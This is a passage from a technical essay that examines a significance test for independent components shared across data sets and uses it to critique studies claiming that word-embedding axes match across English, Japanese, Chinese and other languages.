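ICA is more than twice as accurate on the MUSE vectors as on the Grave vectors. Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute this to the MUSE vectors already being aligned, but that can't be the reason. According to *Loss in Translation* (2018), the alignment used a variation of Procrustes, which amounts to a rotation, and ICA gives the same axes before and after a rotation. ICA's accuracy also stayed at 43.3 per cent after the random distortion destroyed the alignment.

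The dictionaries can't explain the difference either, since the two sets of vectors had almost the same training pairs (11,977 and 11,965 for Spanish). But the vectors were trained differently. Conneau and colleagues used vectors trained only on lower-cased Wikipedia text, using the skip-gram version of fastText. The Grave vectors were trained mostly on web pages, using the other version, which predicts a word from its neighbours. Wikipedia supplied only about 1 to 2 per cent of the text in the five target languages, according to the word counts that Grave and colleagues report.

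Editions of Wikipedia cover many of the same subjects in a similar style, which could give their word vectors similar themes. Conneau and colleagues found some support for this when translating words from English to Italian. The accuracy of the Procrustes method rose from 44.9 to 63.7 per cent when they replaced vectors trained on web pages with fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia. They attributed only about two points of the gain to the change of algorithm and suggested that words occur together in similar ways in the two Wikipedias.

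Yamagiwa and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because both supervised methods did worse on the MUSE vectors than on the Grave vectors. Training on Wikipedia therefore didn't make the languages easier to map onto each other overall, although it may have made their individual axes correspond better. Web pages contain a lot of repeated text, and Grave and colleagues removed 37 per cent of their crawl as duplicate lines. Any remaining menus, notices and advertisements could create small groups of words with extreme scores, and these groups might differ between languages' websites. ICA is designed to find such groups, but they need not affect Procrustes, which fits the dictionary words directly. Lower-casing would also prevent axes for capital letters, like those that Zobnin found in Russian.

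The general quality of the vectors is a less likely cause. When Grave and colleagues added web text to models trained on Wikipedia, analogy accuracy changed by less than two points in Spanish, French, German and Italian. Both versions were otherwise trained the same way, so running ICA on each would show how much the web text affects the match between axes.

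## A significance test for axes shared between data sets

Greedy pairing gives every axis a partner, so a researcher needs a cut-off to separate shared axes from those paired only because they were left over. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013) derived one for brain scans in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, and Li and colleagues later applied it to languages. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar run ICA separately on each person's data and count a component as significant if the versions found in at least two people are more similar than would be expected by chance.

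The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity every few seconds in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Each person's recording is a matrix X with one row per time point and one column per voxel. ICA factors it as X = AS, and each row of S is a map with one value per voxel. One map might have high values in the areas that control movement. These parts have the following counterparts in word embeddings.

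| brain imaging | word embeddings |
|---|---|
| person | language |
| voxel | word and its translation |
| time point | coordinate of the word vectors |
| component (a map of the brain) | axis (the scores of all translated words) |

Below, r is the number of data sets and d the number of components in each. (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar write n for the number of components, but here n is the number of columns.)

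### The null hypothesis

A significance test compares the data with a null hypothesis, which describes precisely what the data would look like if there were no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that components from different data sets resemble one another only by chance. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar model two sources of randomness.

One is a failed ICA search. Whitening works, but the program then picks a rotation at random, with all rotations equally likely. If S_k contains the true components of data set k, the program returns

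Ŝ_k = U_kᵀS_k,

where U_k is a random orthogonal matrix.

The other is that the true components are unrelated, as they would be if English and Japanese had no themes in common. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar model this by drawing every row of every S_k independently from the same distribution, p_s. They cannot use another random rotation because rotating the true components would make them dependent, which would violate the ICA model.

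Hyvärinen and Ramkumar estimate the chance level from the similarities in the data, without writing down a formula for p_s. A formula would have to describe how strongly neighbouring voxels resemble one another, because treating them as independent would underestimate chance similarities. Words pose the same problem. *Ship*, *boat* and *vessel* have similar scores on many axes, so together they provide less evidence than three unrelated words. The chance level of 0.014 calculated earlier for Yamagiwa and colleagues' correlations was probably too low, because it treated about 5,000 English words as independent.

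### How similar unrelated components can be

After each row has been given a mean of 0 and a length of 1, the similarities between data sets k and l form the d × d matrix

Γ = Ŝ_k Ŝ_lᵀ.

The matrix entry γ in row i and column j is the correlation between component i of one data set and component j of the other.

The distribution of γ is easiest to find when both data sets have exactly the same true components and ICA has rotated each set at random. In that case Γ = U_kᵀU_l, which is itself a random orthogonal matrix, and each of its rows is a random direction in d dimensions. One way to produce such a direction is to draw d independent normal numbers ξ₁ to ξ_d and divide them all by the length of the resulting vector. The square of the first entry is then

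γ² = ξ₁² / (ξ₁² + ξ₂² + … + ξ_d²).

*Eigenvectors of random matrices* (2016) writes this kind of ratio as a/(a + b), where a is the square of one standard normal variable and b is the sum of the squares of d − 1 others, all independent. So a and b follow chi-squared distributions with 1 and d − 1 degrees of freedom, and the ratio follows the distribution Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2). Its mean is 1/d because the d squares in a row add up to 1.

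Real data sets do not have identical components, and each map also contains noise, so chance similarities are usually smaller than this. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar therefore keep the shape of the distribution but replace d with a number ñ, the effective dimension, which they estimate from the data:

γ² ~ Beta(1/2, (ñ − 1)/2), with ñ = 1/(average of γ²).

The average covers all d² similarities in every pair of data sets. A typical chance similarity is about 1/√ñ. In the brain scans, ñ was between 100 and 500, depending mainly on the number of components, so a typical chance similarity was 0.10 to 0.045. The smallest possible value of ñ is d, reached when the components of all the data sets span the same space. If every column were an independent observation and the components were pure noise, ñ would be close to n.

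### Why the test needs no simulation

The obvious way to find the chance level would be to rotate the estimated components at random thousands of times and record the similarities. If V_k and V_l are the new rotations, the similarity matrix becomes

Γ̃ = V_k Γ V_lᵀ.

Each estimate Ŝ_k already includes a random rotation under the null hypothesis, and rotating it again gives another random rotation. The simulated similarities would therefore have the right distribution. But the formula for ñ uses only the average of the squares, which no rotation can change:

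sum of γ̃² = trace(Γ̃Γ̃ᵀ) = trace(V_k ΓΓᵀ V_kᵀ) = trace(ΓΓᵀ) = sum of γ².

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar can therefore calculate ñ directly from the original similarities.

This shortcut means that true matches also enter the average. Suppose that each data set has 40 components and that the mean squared similarity between unrelated components is 1/400. The 1,600 squares for a pair of data sets then add up to 4, and ñ is 400. If 20 components in each data set have true partners in the others, with similarities of 0.5, the sum becomes

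1,580 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.25 = 8.95,

and ñ falls to 1,600/8.95, or 179. A lower ñ implies larger chance similarities, so the test becomes stricter. With 12 such data sets and an error rate of 5 per cent, the similarity needed to start a cluster rises from 0.25 to 0.37. A genuine match at 0.3 would then no longer be enough.

This strictness is partly justified, because if ICA had returned random rotations of data sets that share 20 themes, the shared content would spread over all 1,600 similarities and increase them. But if the data sets had nothing in common, the average would include no true matches, so an ñ that includes them is too low for that part of the null hypothesis.

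### Starting a cluster and adding to it

A component can belong to only one cluster, and its most likely partner in another data set is the component most similar to it. For each component, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar therefore store only the largest similarity it has with any component in each of the other data sets. This cut both memory use and computing time by a factor of about 20 on the largest problem where they could compare it with their earlier program.

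The largest of d chance similarities tends to be much larger than a typical one, so its p-value needs a correction. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme.) If a single similarity has the p-value p, and the d similarities are independent, the p-value for the largest of them is

1 − (1 − p)^d.

With 40 components, a p of 0.001 becomes 0.039.

A cluster begins with two components from different data sets whose similarity is significant. Because a cluster that does not exist is a serious error, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar use the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate α by the number of tests m:

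α/m, with m = d × r(r − 1)/2.

The probability of even one false cluster should then be below α.

When adding further components to a cluster, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar accept a few mistakes and limit the false discovery rate, the proportion of accepted results that are false. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and chooses a cut-off that depends on how many are small. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar do not use it because it would limit the proportion of false connections, and they want to limit the proportion of false components. A true cluster of ten components has 45 connections between its members. If one false connection adds an eleventh component, only 1 of 46 connections is false (2 per cent), but 1 of 11 components is false (9 per cent).

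They derive their own limit from the number of chances for error. A cluster with c true components has none from the other r − c data sets, so there are c(r − c) stored connections through which a false component could enter. If each is tested at level a, the expected number of false additions is at most a × c(r − c), or a(r − c) for each true component. Choosing

a = α/(r − 2)

keeps this at or below α for every cluster, since c is at least 2. With three data sets the divisor is 1, so adding the third component requires no correction beyond the one for the largest of d similarities. With two data sets there is nothing to add.

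### Twelve data sets of 40 components

Twelve data sets form 66 pairs, and with 40 components each,

m = 40 × 66 = 2,640.

For an error rate of 5 per cent, a component can start a cluster only if its largest similarity has a p-value below 0.05/2,640, or about 0.000019. Because this similarity is the largest of 40, the equivalent threshold for a single similarity is about 0.00000047, which is 0.05 divided by the total of 105,600 similarities. To join an existing cluster, a component's largest similarity needs a p-value below 0.05/10, or 0.005, which is equivalent to about 0.000125 for a single similarity.

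A formula in the slides by Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2011), *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, converts these levels into similarities. With ñ in place of d, it states that

t = γ√(ñ − 1) / √(1 − γ²)

follows Student's t distribution with ñ − 1 degrees of freedom. For ñ = 200, the level for starting a cluster corresponds to t = 5.21, so the smallest significant similarity is

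γ = 5.21 / √(5.21² + 199) = 0.35.

The table gives the results for three values of ñ.

| ñ | typical chance similarity | needed to start a cluster | needed to join one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Without correction, the cut-off at ñ = 200 would be only 0.14, and about 5,280 of the 105,600 similarities would exceed it by chance. The test uses the square of each similarity, so the sign does not matter.

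The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of chance similarities. The test estimates ñ only from the average squared similarity, but the cut-off for a new cluster is about five times the typical chance similarity. If very large chance similarities are more common than the Beta distribution predicts, the test will produce too many false clusters even when ñ is correct.

### Single, median and complete linkage

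A cluster can contain at most one component from each data set. To extend a cluster, the program searches the data sets not yet represented in it, and the linkage rule determines how many of the existing members a new component must resemble.

- Single linkage requires one significant connection to the cluster.
- Median linkage requires more than half of the connections to be significant.
- Complete linkage requires all of them to be significant.

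Suppose a cluster has five members and ñ is 200, so a candidate needs a similarity of 0.27 to join. A candidate with similarities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to the five members can join under single or median linkage, but not under complete linkage. Complete linkage also requires the candidate to be every member's closest match in the new data set, because the program stores only the strongest connections.

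Single linkage can put barely related components in the same cluster. A component about ships could link to one about harbours, which could link to one about coastal towns, which might have little to do with ships. Complete linkage prevents this, but one weak connection can exclude a component that belongs in the cluster, and a theme can be split between several small clusters.

### False positives in simulations

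Hyvärinen and Ramkumar tested the method on artificial data with 12 subjects and 40 components each, the same sizes as in the calculation above. Each component was a map on a 25 × 25 grid, a size they chose because it gave an ñ similar to that of real scans. In the basic version, six subjects shared 20 components, each a small patch of activity with noise added separately for every subject. The other six subjects had only random patterns. The peak of each patch ranged from one to five times the standard deviation of the noise. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar set both error rates to 10 per cent and ran 250 trials.

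They also tried the basic version with more of the subjects and components consistent, with complete linkage, and with Laplacian noise, which produces more extreme values than the normal noise it replaced. The proportion of trials with at least one false cluster reached 10 per cent in many cases and rose to 15 per cent with Laplacian noise. With 250 trials, a true rate of 10 per cent would have a standard error of 1.9 points, so the excess over 10 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. The false discovery rate for added components was always clearly below 10 per cent.

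The result for Laplacian noise matters for words because word axes have much longer tails than a Laplacian distribution. The median kurtosis of Yamagiwa and colleagues' English axes is 30.1, compared with 3 for a Laplacian distribution. A few extreme words could therefore produce a large similarity by chance, as in the matching of the seven languages. Averaging over thousands of translated words instead of 625 grid points should reduce this effect, but the simulations do not include tails this long. A test on words could therefore produce more false clusters than its nominal error rate allows.

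### Results on brain scans

The real data were ten-minute scans of ten healthy people at rest. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar reduced each scan to a fixed number of dimensions by PCA and ran FastICA on it. They tried five combinations of settings, using the same α for both kinds of error.

| components per person | α | linkage | clusters | average size | share of all components in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
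| 48 | 0.05 | single | 25 | 6.92 | 36.1% |
| 48 | 0.05 | complete | 36 | 4.14 | 31.0% |
| 48 | 0.01 | complete | 34 | 3.88 | 27.5% |
| 75 | 0.05 | complete | 93 | 3.92 | 48.7% |
| 25 | 0.05 | complete | 18 | 4.22 | 30.4% |

Complete linkage produced 11 more clusters than single linkage, but its clusters were smaller and contained fewer components in total. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar found that single linkage sometimes grouped rather different maps together, so they suggest complete linkage for these data.

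Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 had little effect because it hardly changes the cut-off. At ñ = 200, the similarity needed to start a cluster with these ten data sets would rise only from 0.35 to 0.37.

Even with single linkage, 307 of the 480 components joined no cluster. With complete linkage, the average cluster included only about four of the ten people. Some of the unmatched components may be specific to one person. But Hyvärinen and Ramkumar point out that one FastICA run returns only some of the components it could have found, so a component can fail to match because the run on another person's data returned a different set. The number of components also matters. They cite Abou-Elseoud and colleagues, who found that a well-known brain network appeared as one component when the data had 10 dimensions but as up to four when the data had 50.

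Both problems could affect word embeddings. If a theme has one axis in English but two in Japanese, each Japanese axis may be only moderately similar to the English one, and only one of them can join the English axis's cluster. The lack of a significant partner for an axis is therefore weak evidence that the other language lacks the theme.

A significant cluster may not be meaningful. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar note that their test does not distinguish brain activity from artefacts, and that artefacts sometimes form consistent clusters. In word embeddings, an axis for website menus could likewise pass the test if websites in each language used similar menus.

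### The earlier test of the mixing matrix

The first version of the test, which Hyvärinen published in 2011, compares the columns of A rather than the rows of S. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar explain in their slides that it assumes a single whitening matrix suits all the data sets. Under the null hypothesis, the whitened columns are random rotations of one another, so the effective dimension is d and the t formula applies without any estimation. The similarity measure weights the coordinates by the inverse of their covariance, which is equivalent to whitening the columns before comparing them. In magnetic recordings of brain activity from 11 people, they found 43 clusters, using 64 dimensions and an error rate of 5 per cent.

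The 2013 method gives the same result as the earlier one when applied to mixing matrices if the covariances are equal. The squared similarities for each pair of data sets then sum to d, so ñ = d²/d = d. The earlier test does not work well for the components themselves. In the 2013 simulations, its rate of false clusters sometimes exceeded the chosen 10 per cent, and it found fewer of the true clusters.

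Which test to use depends on what the data sets have in common. In scans of people at rest, maps of brain activity can be similar across people, but the timing of the activity is not, so researchers should compare the rows of S. The same applies to languages whose vectors were trained separately, because a column of A gives the direction of an axis in one language's arbitrary coordinates, which do not correspond to another language's.

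The mixing-matrix test could, however, be useful within one language. In *ISCTEST*, the guide to the software for both tests, Hyvärinen suggests splitting a single data set in two and running ICA on each half. With two halves of a vocabulary, the columns of A can be compared because the vectors have the same coordinates, but the rows of S cannot because the words differ. Unlike repeated runs on the same words, comparing the halves would test whether an axis depends on the particular words in the sample.

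With 300 components in each half and an error rate of 5 per cent, the smallest significant similarity would be about 0.28, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Two axes can therefore be significantly similar and still point in quite different directions. The 0.8 cut-off that Li and colleagues used for the quality index is much stricter because it requires close agreement.

### Conditions for using the test

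The test for components requires the following of the data:

- Each component has mean 0 and length 1.
- The components within a data set are orthogonal, meaning that the correlation between any two is 0.
- Every data set has the same number of components.
- A given column refers to the same thing in every data set.

FastICA meets the first two conditions once the means have been removed and the rows rescaled. Other algorithms that whiten the data and then look for a rotation also meet them. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar are less sure about infomax, a common alternative that does not usually force its components to be orthogonal.

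For brain scans, researchers meet the last condition by fitting every brain to a standard template. For languages, they need a bilingual dictionary, and using one can break the other conditions. If ICA runs on 50,000 words but only some of them have translations, the test can use only the scores of the translated words. The axes are uncorrelated over the whole vocabulary, but not necessarily over the translated part. Researchers can easily restore the mean and length of each row, but they would have to change the axes to restore orthogonality.

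Orthogonality is also a likely reason for Hyvärinen's instruction not to use Icasso output. The central members of Icasso's clusters are not exactly perpendicular, so they are not the rotation of the whitened data that the null hypothesis assumes. Keeping only the most reproducible components would also change ñ, because true matches would probably make up a larger share of the remaining similarities.

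The p-values also assume that the data sets are separate. In *Specific Resting-State Brain Networks in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, Maneshi, Vahdat and colleagues (2014) instead applied the method to repeated analyses of the same scans, taken from ten patients and ten healthy people. They ran a variant of ICA 75 times, changing the random start and the settings, and collected 118 components specific to the patients. With median linkage and error rates of 10 per cent, 111 of the 118 fell into one cluster and six into another. Because all the runs used the same scans, this agreement shows that the algorithm kept returning the same component, but not that the component would appear in a new group of patients.

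## What the test found for English, Japanese and Chinese

Li and colleagues applied the test to the axes that had done best in their repeated runs. In each language, they ranked the 300 Icasso clusters by quality index, kept the top 118 and represented each cluster by its central member, which gave 354 axes in all. They compared axes across languages using 6,903 words that the dictionaries list in all three. They set the error rates for starting a cluster and for adding to one at 1 per cent each.

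The test placed 120 of the 354 axes in 47 clusters.

| languages in the cluster | clusters | axes |
|---|---|---|
| English, Japanese and Chinese | 26 | 78 |
| Japanese and Chinese | 10 | 20 |
| English and Japanese | 7 | 14 |
| Chinese and English | 4 | 8 |
| total | 47 | 120 |

*埋め込み表現の独立成分の言語内・言語間一貫性の分析* (飯森, 松田 and 谷中, 2025), the Japanese-language version of the study, suggests that Japanese and Chinese have more meanings in common than Chinese and English do. Of the clusters shared by only two languages, 10 are Japanese and Chinese, 7 are English and Japanese, and 4 are Chinese and English. These counts are too small to support the claim. If the 21 clusters were assigned at random to three equally likely language pairs, the counts would be at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. The relative gap also narrows when clusters shared by all three languages are included, which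 raises the counts to 36, 33 and 30 respectively.

Li and colleagues print the top three words for six of the three-language clusters. The Japanese and Chinese words are translated here.

| theme | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| words | verb, noun, word | fluency, pronunciation, dialect | speech, fluency, proverb |
| fishing | boat, sail, buoy | fishing industry, fisherman, whaling | fisherman, sampan, whaling |
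| religion | nun, pope, monk | doctrine, worship, congregation | grace, Christ, prayer |
| film | film, gore, cinema | acting, actor, drama | screening, comedy, costume |
| mathematics | sum, cosine, ray | multiplication, integer, mapping | equation, vector, tangent |
| army | war, army, navy | trench, division, infantry | cavalry, infantry, army |

The themes are easy to recognise, but the top words are rarely translations of one another. The Japanese and Chinese lists have four meanings in common (fluency, fisherman, whaling and infantry), the English and Chinese lists have one (army), and the English and Japanese lists have none. On the fishing axis, the English words are about boats, while most of the Japanese and Chinese ones are about catching fish and whales. On the religion axis, the English words all refer to clergy or members of religious orders, while the Japanese and Chinese ones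 are mostly about belief and worship. Two axes can share a broad theme and still rank its words quite differently. The top words can also come from outside the 6,903, in which case the other languages may have no matching entry.

### How much of each language the matches cover

The result can be stated as several different percentages.

| axes counted | compared with | share |
|---|---|---|
| 120 axes in any cluster | 354 axes tested | 33.9% |
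| 120 axes in any cluster | 900 axes, 300 per language | 13.3% |
| 26 axes per language in three-language clusters | 118 tested per language | 22.0% |
| 26 axes per language in three-language clusters | 300 per language | 8.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that about 30 per cent of the axes are similar across languages, which fits the first row. 飯森 and colleagues describe the 47 clusters as about 30 per cent of 118, but 47 is 40 per cent of 118. The division also compares clusters with axes, and no single language has an axis in all 47 clusters. Of the 118 axes tested in each language, English has 37 in clusters (31 per cent), Chinese 40 (34 per cent) and Japanese 43 (36 per cent).

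The 33.9 per cent figure applies only to axes that Li and colleagues had already selected for reproducibility. The 13.3 per cent figure covers all the axes in the analysis, but it counts the 546 left out of the test as unmatched. Some of those might have matched if tested, so 13.3 per cent is best read as the share of axes for which the study offers evidence of a match, not as an estimate of how many axes the languages share.

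Running ICA on each language separately may also miss themes shared among the axes that entered the test. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar point out that separate analyses do not use the likely similarity between data sets. The usual alternative in brain imaging is to estimate one set of components for a whole group of people. This uses the information they share, but it does not guarantee that a group component exists in every person.

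### What counts as a significant match

Li and colleagues report that the smallest correlation the test accepted was 0.147 for two axes starting a cluster and 0.111 for a third axis joining one. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two axes share, so these thresholds correspond to 2.2 and 1.2 per cent.

Two axes can start a cluster with little overlap. Suppose an English axis and a Japanese axis each have one high value for 100 of the 6,903 words and one low value for the rest. Two unrelated sets of 100 would share one or two words by chance. If they share 16, the correlation is 0.148, which is enough to start a cluster even though the other 84 words in each set are different. A Chinese axis needs an overlap of only 13 words to join.

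The thresholds are low because the comparison uses so many words. They also make it possible to recover the effective dimension ñ, which Li and colleagues do not report. The level for joining a cluster is 0.01 for the largest of 118 similarities, which is equivalent to about 0.000085 for a single one and gives t = 3.94. Rearranging the t formula gives

ñ = 1 + t²(1 − γ²)/γ² = 1 + 3.94² × (1 − 0.111²)/0.111² ≈ 1,250.

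The same calculation for the other threshold (t = 5.20, γ = 0.1468) gives about 1,230. An effective dimension near 1,240 therefore explains both thresholds, which is good evidence that the software used Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test for components, with its correction for the largest similarity.

With this value, a typical chance similarity is 1/√1,240, or 0.028. If the 6,903 words were independent observations, it would be only 0.012, and a correlation of about 0.06 would be enough to start a cluster. Related words and true matches both lower ñ, so the test requires a correlation more than twice as large. This threshold is fairly strict in excluding chance matches, but two axes can pass it while having little in common.

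Chance is unlikely to explain many of the clusters. The test aims to keep the probability of even one false cluster below 1 per cent. The true rate may be higher because word axes have such long tails, but even if it were ten times the nominal one, nine out of ten such analyses would contain no false cluster at all. False third members are a little more likely. Each of the 47 starting pairs has two stored connections to the remaining language, each tested at 1 per cent, so chance would add at most

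47 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.94

axes on average. The test added 26.

Li and colleagues give no correlation for any individual cluster, so the strength of the matches is harder to judge, but the effective dimension sets an upper limit on the average. Since ñ is 1 divided by the average squared similarity, the squares of all 3 × 118² = 41,772 similarities must add up to about 33.7. The clusters contain 99 pairs of matched axes, three in each three-language cluster and one in each of the others. Even if those 99 pairs accounted for the entire total, their average squared correlation would be 0.34, meaning that matched axes would have about a third of their variance in common, and their average correlation could not exceed 0.58. Some pairs may be well above this average and others barely past the threshold.

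Li and colleagues also plot a histogram of the similarities for each pair of languages. A red line marks the top 5 per cent, which is not a significance threshold, though it is easily mistaken for one. If a histogram covers all 118 × 118 = 13,924 similarities, nearly 700 of them lie beyond the line, but at most 118 could be one-to-one matches. The clusters contain 33 matches for English and Japanese, 36 for Japanese and Chinese, and 30 for Chinese and English. If the axes were unrelated and ñ = 1,240, one similarity in twenty would exceed 0.056, which is half of what an axis needs to join a cluster.

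### Weaker axes from Japanese and Chinese

The test used 118 axes from each language, but only 64 Japanese and 104 Chinese clusters had passed Li and colleagues' own cut-off of 0.8. The other 54 Japanese and 14 Chinese axes, 19 per cent of all those tested, did not meet it.

The software probably explains this choice. According to Hyvärinen's guide, ISCTEST takes the components as a single three-dimensional array, so every data set must have the same number of them. Li and colleagues could have used the best 64 axes from each language, but would have had to discard 54 good English axes and 40 good Chinese ones.

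Leaving out the weaker axes would probably reduce the number of clusters, because 43 of the 47 include a Japanese axis. The size of the reduction depends on how many of those 43 axes are among the 54 weaker ones, which Li and colleagues do not report. If none are, two thirds of the reproducible Japanese axes have a match in another language, about twice the English proportion. It seems more likely that some of the weaker axes were matched. Those matches could still be real, because the quality index can fall below 0.8 even when eight of ten runs agree closely. But some of the 47 clusters would then be evidence of agreement between languages and not of reproducibility within each one.

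### Icasso output in a test designed for ordinary ICA

Li and colleagues used Icasso output in ISCTEST despite Hyvärinen's instruction not to. The central members of Icasso's clusters need not be perpendicular, so in English, for instance, the central members for ships and harbours could overlap heavily.

Overlapping axes could raise or lower the count. If only English has two overlapping axes, both are candidates for the same Japanese axis, and one may stay unmatched. If Japanese has two as well, the same theme can produce two clusters and be counted twice. Selecting the best 118 axes probably lowers ñ, which makes the test stricter, but it also means fewer comparisons and a slightly smaller correction.

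The selection did not favour axes that match across languages, because Li and colleagues ranked each language's clusters separately. It would be safer to run the test on all 300 axes from one ordinary ICA run per language, then check which matched axes recur in other runs. This would avoid the correlated representatives and the unequal numbers of good axes, and it would include the 546 omitted axes in the matching.

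### Which words entered the comparison

Li and colleagues describe their method as running ICA on n pairs of translated words, but in their results each language has a matrix of 118 rows and 50,000 columns. Only 6,903 of those columns can represent the same word in every language.

If the test used all 50,000 columns, most of them would compare unrelated words and dilute the matches. Suppose that two axes agree perfectly on the 6,903 shared words, are unrelated on the rest, and vary equally on both parts. Their overall correlation would be

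6,903/50,000 = 0.138,

just below the 0.147 needed to start a cluster. Under these assumptions the test could hardly have found 47 clusters. Either it used only the shared words, which seems more likely, or the axes vary much more on the shared words than on the others. In the second case, dilution would have hidden weaker matches, and a test on the shared words alone would find more clusters.

Using all the columns could also create matches that have nothing to do with meaning. Li and colleagues took the other 43,097 words in order of frequency in each language. If the columns kept that order, an English axis on which common words score high would correlate with a similar Japanese axis, even though the words in those columns were not paired as translations.

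### Corrections and counts that do not agree

Li and colleagues write in their appendix that they controlled the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but the level they report for adding an axis is exactly 0.01. Benjamini–Hochberg multiplies the chosen rate by the proportion of tests that are significant, so it would give 0.01 only if every test were significant. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's rule leaves the rate unchanged for three languages, so it gives 0.01.

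The software therefore seems to have used the newer rule. Benjamini–Hochberg would have been stricter. If a fifth of the tests were significant, its significance level would be 0.002, and the threshold for joining a cluster would rise from 0.111 to about 0.122. A few of the 26 three-language clusters might lose their third member.

The appendix also defines the false positive rate incorrectly. It divides the number of false rejections by the number of cases in which the null hypothesis is false, instead of the number in which it is true. In Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test, the rate is instead the probability of finding at least one cluster that doesn't exist. The mistake matters for interpreting the 1 per cent, but it would not affect the count if the software did the calculation.

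Another inconsistency concerns the number of tests. Li and colleagues report a Bonferroni-corrected level of 0.00002754821, which is 0.01 divided by 363. With 118 axes in each of three languages there should be

118 × 3 = 354.

A total of 363 would fit 121 axes per language, but the share of clustered axes in the same table is 33.90 per cent, which is 120 out of 354. The figures may come from different versions of the analysis. Using 354 would lower the threshold for starting a cluster by only about 0.0001, so the difference hardly matters for the result.

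Li and colleagues also do not name the linkage rule. If they used single linkage, a Chinese axis could have joined an English–Japanese pair by resembling only the Japanese axis. In that case, switching to complete linkage could turn some of the 26 three-language clusters into two-language ones. There would still be about 47 clusters, but they would contain fewer than 120 axes.

The code could settle most of these questions, but no one has released it. 飯森 and colleagues name *ExploreIca* as its repository, where by January 2026 des737 had posted only a promise to release the code "within the next few months". The Japanese version repeats the counts, the 118 × 50,000 matrices and the reference to Benjamini–Hochberg, but omits the table of thresholds.

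Of these points, the weaker Japanese axes are the most likely to change the number of clusters noticeably, and the linkage rule is the most likely to change how many clusters span all three languages. The choice of columns would matter more than either if the test did use all 50,000. Neither correction for multiple testing makes much difference.

### What the human ratings measure

Li and colleagues asked five people proficient in all three languages whether the matched axes were similar enough in meaning. The questionnaire listed the top words from each language, and raters were to tick a box if all the words belonged to the same category.

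The form includes two examples to show raters how to decide. In the first, the English words are *eyes*, *see* and *rib*, and the Japanese and Chinese words are about eyes and looking. Raters should tick the box here, overlooking an odd word such as *rib*. In the second, the English and Chinese words are about art, but the Japanese words mean *courtesy*, *string* and *redundancy*, so raters should leave the box empty.

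Li and colleagues do not report how many boxes the raters ticked. They report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far several raters agree with one another beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ).

Five raters form ten pairs. For each item, P is the proportion of those pairs that gave the same answer, and P̄ is its average over all items. P̄ₑ is the agreement expected if the raters answered at random but kept the same overall proportions of yes and no. The reported values are 0.702 for P̄, 0.531 for P̄ₑ and 0.364 for kappa.

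Kappa measures the raters' agreement with one another, not their agreement with the test. If all five people rejected the same 62 out of 100 matches and accepted the other 38, kappa would be 1, its highest possible value, although they had rejected most of the matches. Reversing every answer would also leave kappa unchanged. A kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 counts as fair agreement on a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, but that is agreement among the raters. It doesn't show that the axes "agree fairly with human valuation", as Li and colleagues conclude. 飯森 and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

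The chance term does contain some information about the answers. If p is the proportion of yes votes, two random votes agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.531,

which has two solutions, p = 0.62 and p = 0.38. On average, then, either three of the five raters accepted a match or only two did. The published figures cannot distinguish a modest majority in favour from a modest majority against.

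The raters often disagreed. P is 1 when all five give the same answer, 0.6 when they split four to one, and 0.4 when they split three to two. An average of 0.702 therefore means that they were unanimous on between about 26 and 50 per cent of the items.

It is also unclear which matches the raters saw. The form asks about three languages, which suggests they saw the 26 three-language clusters, but with 26 items and five answers each, P̄ could be 0.700 or 0.708 and nothing in between. All 47 clusters would fit better, since P̄ could then be 33/47, or 0.702, and a split of 147 votes to 88 would give a kappa of 0.364. Other numbers of items would fit too. If the raters did judge all 47, then 21 of the items had matched axes from only two languages, and it is not clear how the raters should have answered a question about three.

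The number of yes votes for each cluster would show whether people accept the matches. Raters would also need to judge some deliberately mismatched axes, because people who can overlook *rib* in a list about eyes might also find a common theme in axes that have none. Li and colleagues mention no such control, and without one even 62 per cent acceptance is hard to interpret.

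## What agreement between languages shows about universality

Yamagiwa and colleagues describe the axes they found as "nearly universal". This could mean at least three different things:

- Some axes are common to the languages tested.
- Most axes are common to most languages.
- The axes reflect how people organise meaning, whichever language they speak.

There is strong evidence that languages share some axes. The consistency test found 47 clusters in three languages, far more than chance would produce, and matched axes helped to translate words that were not used in the matching.

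There is much less evidence that most axes are shared by most languages. Only 26 of the 300 axes in each language matched across English, Japanese and Chinese. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared seven of the 157 languages for which Grave and colleagues trained vectors, and all seven have a lot of text online. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmaps show only five words per axis and say they are looking for a better way to verify the shared structure.

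Neither main study tests whether the axes reflect human thought. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) explain why this is hard to test. If languages simply reflect the world, embeddings trained on enough text should have nearly the same shape in every language. The shapes could differ if languages impose their own structure on the world, as Spanish does by using *dedo* for both fingers and toes. Studies of speakers are necessarily small, and large studies usually measure meaning with word vectors, which is circular if the question is whether the vectors reflect meaning.

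### Other reasons why axes might agree

Axes could match across languages for reasons that have little to do with how people think. Each reason suggests a test.

| possible reason for the agreement | test |
|---|---|
| the same algorithm produced all the vectors | train each language with a different algorithm |
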